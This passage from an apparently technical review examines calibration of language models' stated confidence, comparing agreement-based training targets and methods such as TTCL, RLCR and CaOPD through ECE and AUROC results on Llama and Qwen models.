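When Sydney is the most common answer, methods based on agreement teach the model to be more confident in a wrong answer. This isn't a problem if each answer's share of the samples is calibrated across many questions. But if answers with a 62.5% share are right only 40% of the time, training teaches the model to be overconfident.

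Hedna and colleagues tested this risk by replacing SECL's target with the agreement among ten samples and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. Llama-3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 before training and 0.050 with the original target. They attribute the failure to systematic overconfidence in the answer shares, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that these shares are often overconfident in instruction-tuned models. Agreement has worked as a target in other settings, since Self-Calibration and TTCL used it to lower ECE on other questions and mostly with larger models. Engineers therefore need some labelled answers to check whether the shares are calibrated before training on them.

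Calibrated shares can also become miscalibrated during training. In the earlier example of a favourite answer with a 60% share that is right 60% of the time, repeated majority rewards would push a confidence target based on fresh votes to almost 1. With TTCL's stored shares, the target would be at most 0.73 after 40 passes, even if the model gave the majority answer every time from the first pass. This reduces the potential overconfidence from 40 points to 13. However, stored shares also make the target too low if the model's accuracy has improved considerably since the start.

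### Whether stated confidence follows the answers

A model might state 60% because it would give the same answer in about 60% of its samples, or because it has learned to write "60%" after questions of a certain kind. Either estimate could be well calibrated on familiar questions, but the one based on a learned association could become inaccurate on new questions or after further training changes the model's answers.

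TTCL shows that stated confidence doesn't have to match the current answer share. It trains answers and confidence with separate rewards, and its stored shares keep the confidence target from rising as the answers become more uniform. The model can then give the same answer almost every time but still state moderate confidence. This is useful if the original shares were calibrated, but the stated confidence then describes an earlier version of the model.

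Tests on new subjects give mixed evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, which lowered its ECE on AMC from 0.338 to 0.080. On Natural Questions, ECE fell only from 0.873 to 0.730, and the model still stated an average confidence of 86% while being right 13% of the time. Evidently it hadn't learned to recognise in general when it was likely to fail.

Training on factual questions carried over to mathematics much better. Qwen3-4B trained this way had lower ECE on four of five mathematics benchmarks than the same model trained on mathematics. Its AUROC on AMC also rose from 0.703 to 0.779, so it must have learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong. Its low accuracy on factual questions may have taught it to state lower confidence, which could explain the lower ECE, but a uniform reduction in confidence couldn't have raised AUROC.

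CaOPD's improvement in calibration also carried over partially to a subject the model wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues report that after training on tool use with SDFT, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.599 on chemistry without CaOPD and 0.358 with it. Training on chemistry itself with CaOPD gave an ECE of 0.266. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to reflect both some general information about difficulty and habits specific to the training questions.

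These experiments compare stated confidence with accuracy, not with answer shares. A more direct test would start with a model whose stated confidence is calibrated, train only its answers on majority votes, and check whether its stated confidence rises with the answer shares. Training with only TTCL's answer reward did produce much worse calibration than training with both rewards. But Qwen3-8B already stated about 98% confidence on the mathematics benchmarks before this training, so its stated confidence had little room to rise.
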